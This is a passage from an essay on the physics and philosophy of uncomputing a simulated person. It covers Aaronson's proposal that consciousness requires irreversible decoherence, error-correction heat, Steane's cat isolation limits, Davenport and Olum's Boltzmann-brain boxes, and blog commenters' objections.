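Everyone involved would know that the experiment had taken place, but no record anywhere could show whether the simulation ran on that occasion or the machine stood idle. Bennett distinguishes such information, like which path a particle took through an interferometer, from escaped heat. He says that afterwards it "can best be thought of as never having existed". In an abstract on the same theme, *Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa*, he writes that "even God does not remember" it.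 Replying to a reader of his 2014 talk, Aaronson likewise distinguished events that left no evidence anyone could collect from events for which any evidence would violate physical law. His example of the latter was a simulation in one branch of a double-slit experiment whose branches later recombined.

The table compares what each procedure leaves behind.

| Procedure | Traces of content | Traces of occurrence |
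|---|---|---|
| Deletion or restored checkpoint | scattered in heat and radiation | yes |
| Ideal uncomputation with an answer copied out | the answer | yes |
| Ideal uncomputation started by an operator | none | yes |
| Ideal uncomputation controlled by an isolated qubit | none | none |

### How a machine can give off heat and keep its secrets

Real qubits are never perfectly isolated, and a simulation of a person would take a vast number of operations. Aaronson pointed out that reversing such a simulation perfectly would require quantum fault tolerance, which means computing with encoded data and correcting errors along the way. Error correction gives off heat, but the heat need not contain any information about the simulation.

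A simple code shows why. The machine encodes the one-qubit state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ in three qubits as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. It then measures whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree, without measuring any qubit by itself. If noise has flipped the first qubit, the state is α|100⟩ + β|011⟩. In both terms, the first two qubits disagree and the last two agree, so the machine flips the first qubit back. These measurement results, called the syndrome, contain no information about α or β, or about whether the encoded bit is 0 or 1. This code corrects only a single flipped bit. Full quantum codes use the same principle to correct errors in the signs of the amplitudes as well.

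The machine has to store each syndrome and then erase it to make room for the next, and Landauer's principle applies to that erasure. *Landauer's erasure, error correction and entanglement* compares the error-correction cycle to a refrigerator. Noise raises the entropy of the data, correction lowers it, and resetting the measuring apparatus passes that entropy to the surroundings. *An entropic analysis of approximate quantum error correction* (2013) likewise finds that the surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the correction removes.

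Faulty measurements increase the energy needed for erasure. *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of a recorded syndrome bit, which the machine must erase, from the information the bit provides about the error. Suppose that an error occurs 1 per cent of the time and the measurement is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The recorded bit then has an entropy of about 0.14 bits, of which only about 0.06 is information about the error. Erasing the other 0.08 bits also takes energy, though they reflect only the measuring device's faults.

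Some qubits may also escape. *Information-theoretic interpretation of quantum error-correcting codes* gives the condition for recovering from this loss: the remaining qubits must contain all of the correlation with the encoded information. When they do, the lost qubits by themselves reveal nothing about the data. A well-designed machine could therefore lose qubits and emit heat throughout the ten minutes, and someone who collected all the lost qubits and heat would learn about the noise but not about the pain.

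This is an ideal, because if more errors occur at once than the code can handle, the machine may make the wrong correction, and information about the computation can leak out. The heat must also be the same whether or not the simulation runs. If running it made errors more frequent, the syndromes would carry a trace that it had run, and the control qubit would lose its interference.

### Why a cat is harder

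A living body has no encoded data or program to run in reverse, so undoing ten minutes of a cat's life would require reversing the motion of its molecules. In the nineteenth century, Josef Loschmidt objected to Ludwig Boltzmann's account of entropy by arguing that a gas would return to its earlier state if all its molecules reversed their velocities. Boltzmann reportedly challenged him to reverse them.

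Garner and Vedral asked how large an object one could reverse with all the resources of the universe, assuming that one had to track it in full detail. They took the amount of information in an object of radius r to be (r/l)², where l is the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. They let all of it change once in every Planck time, t_P, about 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The record of these changes over a time t must fit into a universe of radius R, which gives

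r ≤ R√(t_P/t).

The universe's storage could track an object that has been evolving since the Big Bang only if its radius were no more than about ten microns. If the tracking used irreversible steps, the limit would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus. For ten minutes of tracking, the same formula allows a radius of a few hundred metres, so tracking a cat for that long would take only about a millionth of the universe's storage, even at this extreme level of detail. A reversible computer doesn't need this tracking, because its operator can apply the inverse of each instruction without knowing what state the machine is in.

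Isolation is a more serious obstacle. The physicist Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, considers a 4 kg cat in a superposition of two places 10 cm apart for one second. Gravity changes the relative phase of the two parts, which determines how they interfere. A change of about 10⁻³³ m/s² in gravitational acceleration would reverse their relative sign, so the experimenter would have to know or control gravity at the Earth's surface to about one part in 10³⁴.

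The air around the cat is far more sensitive, because every collision between molecules magnifies small differences in their paths. Steane calculates that a change in acceleration of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ m/s² would substantially alter the motion of a gas at ordinary temperature and pressure after about 50 collisions per molecule, or ten nanoseconds. Moving one hydrogen atom on the far side of the Milky Way by a nanometre would be enough to do this.

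Shielding the cat might not work even in principle. Steane notes that an instrument able to cancel such small changes in gravity would have to be as sensitive to them as the cat is. It would then respond to the cat's own pull, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ m/s² at 10 cm, and so become part of the system that needs isolating. Electric and magnetic noise and thermal radiation cause similar difficulties. Isolating the cat would still leave the task of reversing the motion of some 10²⁶ water molecules.

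The 10 cm separation makes Steane's example harder in one respect than comparing a cat in pain with the same cat at rest, where most of the mass would be in nearly the same place. But the estimate for the gas doesn't depend on the separation, and Steane describes the tumbling of water molecules in a cat's body as chaotic too.

Physicists often call these problems "technical difficulties", but Steane thinks the phrase is wrong because it assumes knowledge nobody has. There is no agreed quantum theory of gravity, and the experiment would need existing theories to hold at a precision far beyond that of any test so far. Physical possibility also depends on whether the matter in the actual universe could form the necessary apparatus. Steane mentions a proposal by Nicolas Gisin and colleagues that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information. If that is right, the present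 state of a chaotic system leaves many details of its later state undetermined, and the interference experiment with the cat would be strictly impossible. Steane leaves the question open.

A fault-tolerant computer could avoid much of this, because it does not need every molecule to retrace its path. The atoms in its casing can end up anywhere, as long as the encoded state returns to s₀ and nothing that leaves the machine depends on the simulation. So if anyone is ever uncomputed without a trace, it is much more likely to be a simulated person than a cat or a human in a sealed room.

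## Aaronson's proposal that consciousness requires irreversibility

A machine can uncompute a simulated person without a trace only if no information about that person escapes at any point in the run. In his 2014 talk, Aaronson suggested that a system isolated this well can't be conscious. If he is right, a perfectly uncomputed run contains no pain, even when the simulated person appears to be suffering.

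### What the proposal requires

Aaronson accepts that any suitably organised matter can be conscious, and that suitable organisation probably involves complex computation. He also requires the system to take part fully in the arrow of time, the one-way direction in which entropy rises and records accumulate. It must keep amplifying microscopic fluctuations into "stable, copyable, macroscopic classical records", and this amplification must be irreversible and intrinsic to how the system works.

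A nerve cell might amplify a microscopic event into one that leaves lasting records. Its membrane contains sodium channels, tiny pores that open and close partly at random. If one channel opened a moment early, it could make a cell fire that would otherwise have stayed quiet. That cell could set off others, and half a minute later the person might say "tea" instead of "coffee". The word would leave records in the listener's memory, in the moving air and in heat that radiates into space. Aaronson calls this irreversible decoherence because nobody can undo it, even in principle. His main example is information that has left the Earth at the speed of light.

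Aaronson proposes irreversibility as a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one. Single qubits decohere, and he doesn't think they are conscious. Even a system that decoheres irreversibly and passes the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for human, might lack something else that consciousness needs, and he doesn't claim to know what that would be.

Aaronson's proposal differs from better-known ideas about quantum mechanics and the mind. He sees no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer, and he thinks its information processing is classical. He also rejects the idea that consciousness causes decoherence, because decoherence happens all the time in stars and asteroids, where nobody is present. He wants to find a defensible line between systems that are conscious and systems that aren't, which he calls the "Pretty-Hard Problem". He doesn't try to explain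 why anything is conscious.

Aaronson doesn't claim that the proposal is true. He told his audience that he was presenting it more out of intellectual obligation than conviction, because it would solve so many puzzles if it were correct.

### The clean digital abstraction layer

A Geiger counter also amplifies microscopic events into lasting records, since each click starts with a single particle. Aaronson excludes it, along with photodetectors and computers that contain quantum random-number generators, because each has what he calls a clean digital abstraction layer. This is a level of description that an observer could read and copy without damaging the system, and that is enough to predict what the system will do in a given environment. Quantum uncertainty may still affect the system, but only as random noise with known statistics. Two Geiger counters beside identical sources click at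 different moments, but physicists can calculate how often each sequence of clicks will occur, and either counter could replace the other.

In an ordinary computer, this layer consists of large-scale quantities such as the voltages in the transistors. Anyone who recorded them could load them into a second machine, and the two would respond identically to the same input. The atoms in the chip jiggle, but engineers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 far enough apart that the jiggling almost never turns one into the other.

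Nobody knows whether a brain has a clean digital abstraction layer. Aaronson imagines tiny robots that scan someone's brain in enough detail to build a copy. If the copy always behaved like the original, apart from small differences due to chance quantum events, the brain would have such a layer. But the robots might need details so fine that they can't be copied because of the no-cloning theorem, which says that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A CNOT gate, for example, copies a definite 0 or 1, but it turns a qubit in a superposition into half of an entangled pair.

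These ideas come from Aaronson's earlier essay about free will, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), in which he asked whether anyone could predict a person's choices without destroying the person. Ordinary quantum randomness doesn't rule out prediction in his sense, because physics gives exact probabilities for events such as radioactive decay. He was looking for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can reliably express in probabilities. He suggested that it might come from microscopic details of the early universe that no one has measured and that brains now amplify. He claimed only that this picture makes sense and that evidence could refute it.

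In a 2016 talk, *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson proposed that a being is conscious only if, among other conditions, the fluctuations it amplifies have gone unmeasured and unrecorded since the very early universe. Otherwise someone could in principle trace the fluctuations to their source, work out their statistics and predict the being as well as one can predict a computer with a random-number generator.

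The 2013 essay also uses a thought experiment to explain why the amplification must be intrinsic. A computer runs an AI program that passes the Turing test. Sensors track a gerbil moving around in a box, and the program uses the gerbil's movements to break ties between equally good options. The gerbil is unpredictable in the Knightian sense, so the combined system is both intelligent and unpredictable, but it would be absurd if the program gained anything important from the gerbil. Aaronson considered this the most serious objection aimed specifically at his picture. He answered that the gerbil is just part of the program's environment, because the same program would still be running if another gerbil or a random-number generator took its place. In a brain, it may be impossible to replace the source of the noise without radically changing how the brain thinks.

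### Why copying and rewinding go together

Aaronson connects copying with reversal in a passage on Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which one observer treats another as a reversible quantum system. In his version, agent A is in a superposition of considering two questions, one about its favourite colour and one about its favourite ice cream:

(|1⟩|A₁⟩ + |2⟩|A₂⟩)/√2.

Agent B wants to confirm that A is really in this superposition and isn't considering just one question or the other. The obvious method is to uncompute, which means applying the inverse of the transformation U that produced the superposition and then checking whether everything is back in the starting state. The check always succeeds if A was in the superposition, but succeeds only half the time if A was considering one question. B therefore has to repeat the experiment many times, and each time A goes through the same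 mental processes forwards and backwards.

Aaronson wondered whether A would experience time running backwards, or whether all the forward and backward runs would somehow be a single experience. He thought it at least "a plausible speculation" that A experiences nothing, for reasons connected to B's ability to manipulate A in this way. An observer who can detect the superposition is close to knowing A's exact state, and vice versa. To detect the superposition, B must know and control everything that differs between |A₁⟩ and |A₂⟩, because any difference B missed would act as a trace and destroy the interference. Conversely, if B knew A's exact state, B could load a copy onto a quantum computer and put the copy into a superposition.

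In his 2016 talk, Aaronson repeated that there would be nothing it was like to be Wigner's friend, at least while the experiment was under way.

### The uncomputed, encrypted and triple-run brains

Aaronson tested the proposal on several imaginary brain simulations. One runs on a quantum computer that applies U and then U⁻¹. To reverse the simulation perfectly, the machine would need quantum fault tolerance, which keeps the simulation encoded and prevents it from decohering, so on his proposal the simulation is not conscious. The machine gives off heat when it erases its error records, but in the ideal case that heat contains information only about the noise, not about the simulated person.

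Aaronson credits another case to his former student Andy Drucker. It involves fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a computer simulates someone's brain under this encryption, and the only key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the machine seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Is it producing a conscious mind? Aaronson replies that the case might be impossible to set up. On his view, a conscious simulation would have to amplify microscopic fluctuations, which wouldn't be encrypted and so would leak information about the simulation. If the machine kept the fluctuations out of the computation, it could encrypt everything, but the simulation would then have a clean digital abstraction layer and wouldn't be conscious.

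In the triple run, a computer executes the same brain simulation three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors. Aaronson says that this could create three conscious minds if, and only if, the three runs depended on different sets of decoherence events. On this view, an ordinary computer would create none. If each run did amplify its own fluctuations, voting would not work well as error correction, because the runs would diverge even without errors.

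These cases are puzzling because they involve exact reversal, complete encryption or exact repetition. Each of these features requires a digital layer that an outsider can control, and each depends on keeping microscopic accidents out of the computation. On Aaronson's proposal, a system that keeps them out isn't conscious.

### What follows for the ten-minute run

The proposal supports the no-experience claim, not the cancellation claim. Aaronson made this explicit when a reader accused him of treating torture as unreal if it leaves no evidence. He replied that, in the double-slit example, we have no reason to call what happened suffering rather than a simulation of it. He denied saying that sentient beings suffered in one branch and that we may ignore them. On his proposal, there would have been no torture to undo, although his joking word "untorture" suggests a harm that someone later cancels.

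The proposal also implies that ordinary digital simulations have no experience, whether or not anyone reverses them, so nobody would be in pain if the ten-minute simulation ran on a laptop. A laptop gives off heat and produces plenty of irreversible decoherence, but Aaronson argues that one can separate the heat from the computing. Information passes from the computation into the surroundings, but microscopic fluctuations don't affect what the program does next, except perhaps through a random-number generator with known statistics.

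| System | Does information about it escape irreversibly? | Do microscopic fluctuations shape its behaviour in a way nobody could separate out? | Conscious, on the proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a laptop, reversed or not | yes, in the heat | no | no |
| Perfectly uncomputed simulation | no | no | no |
| Geiger counter | yes | no | no |
| Human brain | yes | unknown | only if they do |

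Aaronson's criterion is whether physics allows someone to copy or reverse the system, not whether anyone does so. A commenter named Ray challenged this by imagining an AI that is as hard to copy as a brain. If someone destroyed all but one copy of it, would the last one suddenly become conscious? Aaronson replied that destroying copies makes no difference. If the laws of physics allow someone to copy the AI and predict its behaviour, that is evidence that it isn't conscious.

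If the proposal is right, no one could ever perfectly uncompute a conscious run, because a conscious machine would amplify fluctuations that nobody could reverse. Any machine that allows perfect uncomputation was therefore never conscious. Conscious machines might still exist. Aaronson imagines computers whose parts are disturbed by microscopic accidents much as neurons are, so that an outsider couldn't predict a machine's behavior, even statistically, without taking it apart. No two would be alike, and he compares them to handmade furniture. Such a machine might suffer, but its operator would have no way to run it backwards.

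Someone who thinks that ordinary simulations can suffer, but that perfectly uncomputed ones can't, would need a weaker condition than Aaronson's, such as requiring only that information about the run escapes for good. This is true of the laptop but not of the ideal quantum computer. That condition would be enough to support the claim that a perfectly uncomputed simulation has no experience, but it would not settle the other puzzles. Three identical runs on three warm laptops would all meet it, and it would still be unclear how many minds they produce.

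### Are solved puzzles a reason to believe it?

Aaronson admits that he has no convincing prior argument for the proposal. He mentions that our sense of passing time may be essential to consciousness and that the passage of time is linked to rising entropy, but he doesn't rely on this. He argues instead that one speculative step removes many paradoxes.

One of Aaronson's puzzles, which he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, involves a fair coin. If it lands tails, an operator starts one copy of a simulation, and if it lands heads, the operator starts 100. You find that you are one of the copies. The puzzle is whether the probability of heads is 1/2, because the coin was fair, or 100/101, because 100 of the 101 possible copies exist only if it landed heads. If digital copies aren't conscious, nobody is ever in this position, so the question doesn't arise.

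A commenter who signed as CS pointed out that biology can produce similar puzzles. The operator could use brains in vats, which needn't be identical as long as none of them can tell which one it is. CS was suspicious of using a problem common to two situations to argue that only one of them is impossible. Aaronson agreed that the puzzles would remain, but thought that exact copies make them much worse. You can often refuse to treat yourself as a random member of some group, such as all the people who have ever lived, but this is harder when the other members have exactly the same experiences as you.

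Any theory that denies consciousness to all the strange cases would remove the same paradoxes. The philosopher John Searle, for example, holds that brains are conscious because of their biological causal powers. Aaronson objects that this only restates the question, and that someone could use the same kind of argument to deny that intelligent aliens or a disliked minority are conscious. He wants a dividing line that outsiders can check and that plausibly matters morally. Copying and reversal meet this standard, because it is unclear what murdering something would mean if anyone could restore it from a backup.

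The weakest step is from this moral difference to a conclusion about experience. A backup gives us a reason to think that deleting a program is less serious than killing a person, because the loss need not be permanent. But pain is bad while it lasts, and having a backup doesn't show that a program can't be in pain. Aaronson calls this step a "speculative leap". He defends it by suggesting that questions about which systems are conscious may really be questions about what we ought to value, since they bear on so many moral questions and seem to make no difference to ordinary factual ones. A commenter named David C found this plausible except in his own case, because whether he was conscious seemed to him a plain question of fact with an obvious answer.

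### Simulations that talk about consciousness

A commenter called N raised a problem for any view on which a perfect simulation of a person lacks experience. Suppose a computer simulates, neuron by neuron, the brain of someone who likes to discuss consciousness. The simulated person will discuss it too, and will insist that they have experiences. If they have none, whatever makes them claim to have experiences has nothing to do with consciousness. But the same pattern of neural activity makes the original person claim it. What makes us say we are conscious would then have nothing to do with whether we are.

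Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, called this a fallacy. He argued that if someone used smoke machines to imitate a burning building, the fire brigade would come, but that wouldn't show that smoke has nothing to do with fire in real buildings. The analogy is not close enough, because a smoke machine makes smoke by a different process from a fire, whereas N's simulation reproduces the brain process that leads to the words, at every level that affects which words are said.

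Aaronson didn't dispute that the simulated person would talk about consciousness as eloquently as the original. But anyone could read the program, or run it on another computer, and see that it determined every word in advance. He expected that once people had done this, their intuitions would change until they regarded the simulation as no more conscious than a book, which can also contain eloquent passages about consciousness.

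Dan Haffey replied that a book contains such passages because a conscious person put them there, while the simulated person produces them with a working copy of the structure that produces them in us. He proposed simulating the whole development of one or more brains in an environment that let them learn language but contained as few references to consciousness as possible. If the simulated brains came up with the idea of subjective experience on their own, Haffey would take this as strong evidence that they meant the same thing by it as we do.

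Aaronson called this the toughest question anyone had asked him so far, and divided the experiment into two versions. In one, the simulated people believe that they are ordinary humans with biological brains. In the other, they know that they are programs and can experiment with copying themselves and one another. He described three possible outcomes:

1. In neither version do they take any interest in the problem of consciousness. This would suggest that whatever makes our brains hard to copy also gives us something that affects our behaviour.
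2. In both versions they say much the same things about consciousness as humans do. Aaronson agreed that this would severely weaken the idea that anything fundamental separates us from them.
3. They write like human philosophers as long as they believe that they are biological, but change their views almost beyond recognition once they see that others can copy, predict and reverse them. He thought this the most likely outcome.

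Haffey answered that he would consider the proposal refuted if the second outcome occurred and the proposal could survive only by denying any causal link between consciousness and what people say about it. A commenter named Jay doubted that the third outcome was likely. He saw no reason for simulated versions of philosophers who already believe that minds are copyable programs to change their minds, since they would learn only that the technology now exists. Aaronson replied that agreeing with an idea is very different from living with it. For example, he said, people who could copy themselves might jump off a bridge to see what it was like, knowing that a backup would replace them.

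Even the third outcome would not answer N's objection. It would show that people's opinions about consciousness depend on whether they believe others can copy them. But the simulated people who thought they were biological would still have described their experiences in the same words as we do, and for the same reasons. If Aaronson's proposal is correct, they would have been wrong about having experiences, and could not have discovered this by introspection. Even if we are right that we have experiences, our evidence for it is no better than theirs was.

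### How much irreversibility, and what kind

The first commenter on the talk, wolfgang, asked whether a large quantum computer that evolves in perfect isolation, and so isn't conscious under the proposal, would suddenly become conscious if a single photon escaped into space. Aaronson answered that decoherence is not sufficient for consciousness. He added that one photon would make no difference on any plausible version of the proposal, because it carries away only a few qubits.

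But one photon can be enough to spoil an interference experiment. A run could therefore leave a permanent trace and still contain no experience, so the absence of a trace is not what distinguishes a run without suffering from one with it. If one photon is too few and the constant losses from a brain may be enough, there should be either a threshold in between or a gradual change. Aaronson doesn't give a threshold. When Daniel Freeman suggested that the proposal worked better as a measure of degrees of consciousness than as a sharp line, Aaronson called this "a very fair reaction".

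Another commenter objected that the condition excludes nothing, because nobody can reverse even a push on a stapler in every physical detail. Aaronson replied that producing entropy isn't enough to take part in the arrow of time. The irreversible processes must also be inseparable from what the system does, and in a digital computer they aren't. He admitted that it is far from obvious whether any object in the universe meets this stricter condition, though brains might.

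The evidence from neuroscience is inconclusive. In his 2013 essay, Aaronson noted that fluctuations in sodium channels might grow chaotically until they affect a decision, perhaps within about 30 seconds. He called this a plausible guess that researchers had neither established nor refuted. The proposal also requires that the fluctuations be impossible to replace with ordinary random noise.

A commenter, BLANDCorporatio, found it odd that consciousness should depend on this kind of sensitivity. Engineers try to protect their machines from stray photons and small faults, and brains also seem fairly resistant to them. People's behavior is mostly predictable too. A brain that evolution had made perfectly reliable would not be conscious under Aaronson's proposal, even if it worked exactly like ours in every other respect, so the commenter said that the proposal made consciousness depend on something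 like shoddy design.

### Conscious to whom?

After the talk, several people told Aaronson that they would accept the proposal if he made it relative to an observer. On this version, if aliens were simulating our universe and could copy, predict and reverse us at will, they should not regard us as conscious, but we should regard one another as conscious because none of us can do these things to the others. There would be no objective facts about who is conscious, only facts about who should regard whom as conscious. Aaronson said that he was "totally fine" with this version and that the choice between it and his original proposal made little difference to him.

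It does make a difference to the ten-minute run. Suppose the machine simulates two people, one in pain and one sitting at the bedside. The operator, who can reverse them both, should say that nobody is suffering, while the person at the bedside should say that the patient is. Both are right, so there is no single answer to whether anyone suffered. The relative version also has the unpleasant moral consequence that the more completely someone controls another being, the less reason they have to regard that being as a victim.

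David C asked Aaronson to suppose that such aliens arrived and showed him that they could copy, predict and rewind him, while nobody could do the same to them. Aaronson agreed that an ethical system, ours or theirs, would then need to have no concern for him. He said he would still feel like a unique centre of consciousness, but the aliens would have shown him how badly mistaken he could be about his own mind. He joked that they should go ahead and kill him if they found it useful, though he would appreciate it if they kept a backup.

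Shmi Nux accused Aaronson of "pulling a Tononi". The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory implies that certain simple grids are conscious, and Tononi had accepted that consequence instead of giving up the theory. Aaronson now seemed willing to keep his own proposal even if it meant denying that humans are conscious. He replied that humans are clear examples of conscious beings as things stand, but would not be clear examples in a world where aliens could copy and reverse them.

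His other replies in the same discussion suggest a different answer. He said he would conclude that the proposal was wrong if brains turned out to have a clean digital abstraction layer. Under the proposal, a being with such a layer isn't conscious. If we learned that we have one, we could conclude either that we aren't conscious or that the proposal is false, and the second conclusion is far more reasonable. A person with toothache who learned that aliens could rewind them should still believe they were in pain, because they would have better evidence for the pain than for any theory about decoherence.

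By 2016, Aaronson was saying that the real test of a view about consciousness is whether its holder would act on it. He thought that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be at most a minor offence. His proposal raises the possibility that deleting the last copy wouldn't be murder either, because the program may not be conscious. He said he would play it safe and not delete it.

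## Whether later events can settle if an experience occurred

Suppose two identical quantum computers, each perfectly isolated, begin the ten-minute simulation at 11:50. They pass through the same states at the same moments until noon. The operator then reverses one machine, which returns to s₀ at 12:10, and opens the other. Light and heat from the opened machine carry information about the simulated person out of the room, and some of that information escapes into space for good.

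Under Aaronson's full proposal, neither simulation is conscious, because both have a clean digital abstraction layer. A weaker condition is that a run contains experience only if information about it permanently escapes. This seems to imply that the person in the opened machine was in pain at 11:55 and the person in the reversed machine was not. Yet at 11:55 the two machines were in exactly the same state, and the operator may not yet have decided which one to open.

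Luke A Somers, a commenter on Aaronson's talk, described a version with a single machine. A quantum coin flip determines whether the machine releases its waste information into space or runs backwards to its starting state. Only one sequence of events leads up to the flip, so Somers thought it made no sense to call the simulated person conscious in one case and not in the other.

### A thousand boxes and ten computers

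Davenport and Olum found the same difficulty in cosmology. In quantum theory, the state of a region of empty space includes a tiny amplitude for every possible arrangement of matter, including a brain with all your present thoughts. Physicists call such chance brains Boltzmann brains. If the squared amplitude is treated as a probability, the probability of a one-kilogram brain that lasts a tenth of a second, long enough to have a thought, is about exp(−10⁵⁰). Infinite space would still contain infinitely many of them. If the reference class, the set of observers among whom you should expect to be typical, includes them all, you should expect to be one of them.

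A brain of this kind can't leave a trace, because space as a whole stays in an unchanging vacuum state. A perfectly reversed computer leaves no trace either, so Davenport and Olum used one as a model of such a brain. In their experiment, an electron reaches a plate with two slits. The path through the lower slit leads straight to a screen. On the path through the upper slit, the electron triggers a reversible computation, which reaches its final state, returns to its initial state and sends the electron on exactly as it arrived. A delay in the lower path makes the arrival times equal. Over many repetitions, the electrons form an interference pattern on the screen, which guarantees that the computation left no trace.

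Now suppose that 1,000 such boxes and ten ordinary computers each simulate a human brain. While you sleep, someone copies the state of your brain into all 1,010 machines and destroys your body. You wake up knowing you are in one of them. If the simulations in the boxes count, the odds are 100 to 1 that you are in a box. If they don't, you can be certain you are in an ordinary computer. You could also give each box a weight of one half, because a measurement would find the electron at the upper slit half the time. The odds would then be 50 to 1.

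Nothing you could do on waking would tell you which odds are right. The simulated people in the boxes reason the same way as those in the ordinary computers. If they believe that boxes don't count, they all conclude that they are in ordinary computers, and either 1,000 people are wrong or nobody is. Offering bets wouldn't help, because someone in a box could never keep their winnings, which would be a trace.

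Davenport and Olum also considered stopping some of the computers at the turning point and opening their boxes. Perhaps the stopped computers should count even if the reversed ones don't. Suppose the operator plans to open 200 boxes. About half will turn out to contain a computer that has run, so the odds that you are in a box are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. If the operator instead opens none, you are certain to be in an ordinary computer. You would have to know what the operator will do later to work out where you are now.

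There are more direct reasons for leaving out observers who leave no trace. A vacuum brain can't communicate, so it can never pass the Turing test, and its thoughts never affect anything else. Davenport and Olum quote William James's remark that "a difference that makes no difference is no difference". But they point out that the same argument would exclude an ordinary person in a box so perfectly sealed that not even gravitational waves could leave it. If someone sealed you in such a box without telling you, it would be very strange to say you no longer counted.

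Their other objection to exclusion draws on Descartes's argument that he must exist because he was thinking. Part of the vacuum state is a brain thinking the same thing, and anyone who excludes it must say that this "Boltzmann Descartes" is wrong. This is less persuasive than the sealed-box objection because it assumes that the brain is really thinking, which a defender of the irreversibility condition would deny. In the sealed-box case, everyone agrees that the person was conscious before the lid closed.

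Aaronson disagrees. Under his proposal, Boltzmann brains aren't conscious because they don't decohere irreversibly, so we can't be among them. He mentions that Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argued that the late universe will probably settle into an unchanging state. Measuring that state would have a tiny chance of finding a brain, but if nobody is there to measure it, there is no reason to say a brain exists.

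Davenport and Olum consider a device that measures a region of the vacuum, finds a brain and supplies enough energy for it to last. The brain then decoheres and exists permanently. But it could have had many thoughts before the measurement, and on the exclusion view those thoughts became real only afterwards. They suggest that this may be no worse than the accepted idea that an electron's spin in a given direction can become definite only when someone measures it.

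The comparison with spin gives less support than it seems to. If an experimenter prepares an electron with its spin pointing sideways and later finds it pointing up, standard quantum mechanics doesn't imply that it was pointing up all along. The measurement creates a fact about the spin from then on, whereas the person in the opened machine must already have been in pain at 11:55. The two sealed runs also lack the electron's indefiniteness. The operator started both machines, so both computations certainly took place, and the only question is whether anyone experienced them.

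Davenport and Olum found neither including nor excluding these observers entirely satisfactory, and concluded that a satisfactory treatment "is yet to be constructed".

### Never reversed, impossible to reverse, or hard to reverse

Whether the operator's choice at noon affects the past depends on what "irreversible" means.

It could mean that nobody ever reverses the run. There would then be pain in the opened run and none in the reversed one, as a defender of the weaker condition wants. But whether there was pain at 11:55 would depend on what happens at noon, and perhaps much later, since someone could in principle still collect the escaped light and reverse the opened run too.

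It could mean that nobody can reverse the run. The operator could have reversed either machine until noon, so neither contained any pain at 11:55, whatever the operator chose. The difficulty now comes after noon. If the opened machine keeps running, the simulated person meets the condition and can have experiences, but remembers ten minutes of agony that nobody felt.

A commenter in *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a LessWrong discussion of the talk, raised a similar problem about a cat embryo in a sealed box. If one atomic nucleus decays, the embryo grows into a cat, and if another decays, the box opens. The commenter asked whether the open box would contain no cat, a conscious cat, or "a cat with no previous consciousness", and then imagined giving the cat a switch that opens the box. If a run is conscious as long as nobody ever reverses it, the cat could make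 its own past conscious by pressing the switch. The commenter found it hard to believe that consciousness depends on future events outside the cat's environment.

Irreversibility could also be a matter of degree. Daniel Freeman, who preferred this version, imagined a quantum computer that simulates two people in conversation being connected to the outside world in stages. At first, a random event outside slightly disturbs a carbon atom in a simulated eye, or warms the simulated room by ten degrees. Later the operator gets a button that warms the room, and finally a monitor and microphone for talking to the people inside. If only information that has already escaped counts, two perfectly isolated machines both have zero irreversibility at 11:55. If information that will escape later also counts, their degree of irreversibility at 11:55 again depends on what happens at noon.

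Somers looked for the irreversibility inside the machine. He called his simulated person Alice and gave her a "Room", a large store of bits that all start at 0. As she thinks, Alice takes 0s from the Room and returns bits that may be 0 or 1. She loses information to the Room, although the machine as a whole loses none. When the 0s run out, she begins to take in 1s, her computation fails and she dies of something like heatstroke. Somers thought that losing information to one's immediate surroundings was the kind of irreversibility consciousness needs. On this view, Alice would be conscious before the coin flip, whatever happened after it.

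This version avoids any dependence on the future, but it makes the answer depend on the details of the program. Bennett's 1973 machine meets Somers's condition, because the work area loses information to the history area during the forward run. The reversible brain simulator modelled on a Feistel network might not meet it, because it needs almost no history. Two simulated people could then have the same thoughts and utter the same cries while only one of them was in pain.

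| What the irreversibility condition requires | Pain at 11:55 in the reversed run? | Pain at 11:55 in the opened run? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever reverses the run | no | yes |
| Nobody could reverse the run | no | no |
| Some information has already left the machine | no | no |
| The simulated person loses information to the rest of the machine | yes, if the program keeps a history | yes, if the program keeps a history |

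Only the requirement that nobody ever reverses the run gives different answers for the two machines. Under any of the other requirements, if the opened run hurt, so did the reversed run.

### A mirror that may return the photons

The commenter wolfgang, who had asked about a single escaping photon, suggested an experiment to find out which version Aaronson had in mind. A large quantum computer thinks deep thoughts but is too well isolated to be conscious. A channel lets out enough photons to end that isolation. A radioactive device sets a mirror at the end of the channel to one of two positions with equal probability. The mirror either sends the photons back into the computer, restoring its isolation, or lets them escape into space. Wolfgang asked whether the computer would be in a superposition of consciousness and unconsciousness, would always be conscious, or would be conscious half the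 time. He guessed that the proposal implied the last.

Aaronson called it a superb question and chose none of the three options. He wrote that if someone could have restored the machine's isolation, that seemed like "a clue that there's no consciousness there at all", even if the photons do escape. He likewise thinks the possibility of copying counts, even if nobody makes a copy.

This reply makes consciousness depend on distant objects instead of the radioactive device. Suppose the mirror is a light year away. If consciousness depends on whether anyone ever reverses the run, it stays undecided for at least a year whether the ten minutes contained pain. If it depends on whether the run could be reversed, the mirror's presence is enough to show that they contained none. An identical machine that sent out identical photons, but had no mirror in their path, might be conscious. Whether the person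 inside was in pain would depend on an object that had never affected them.

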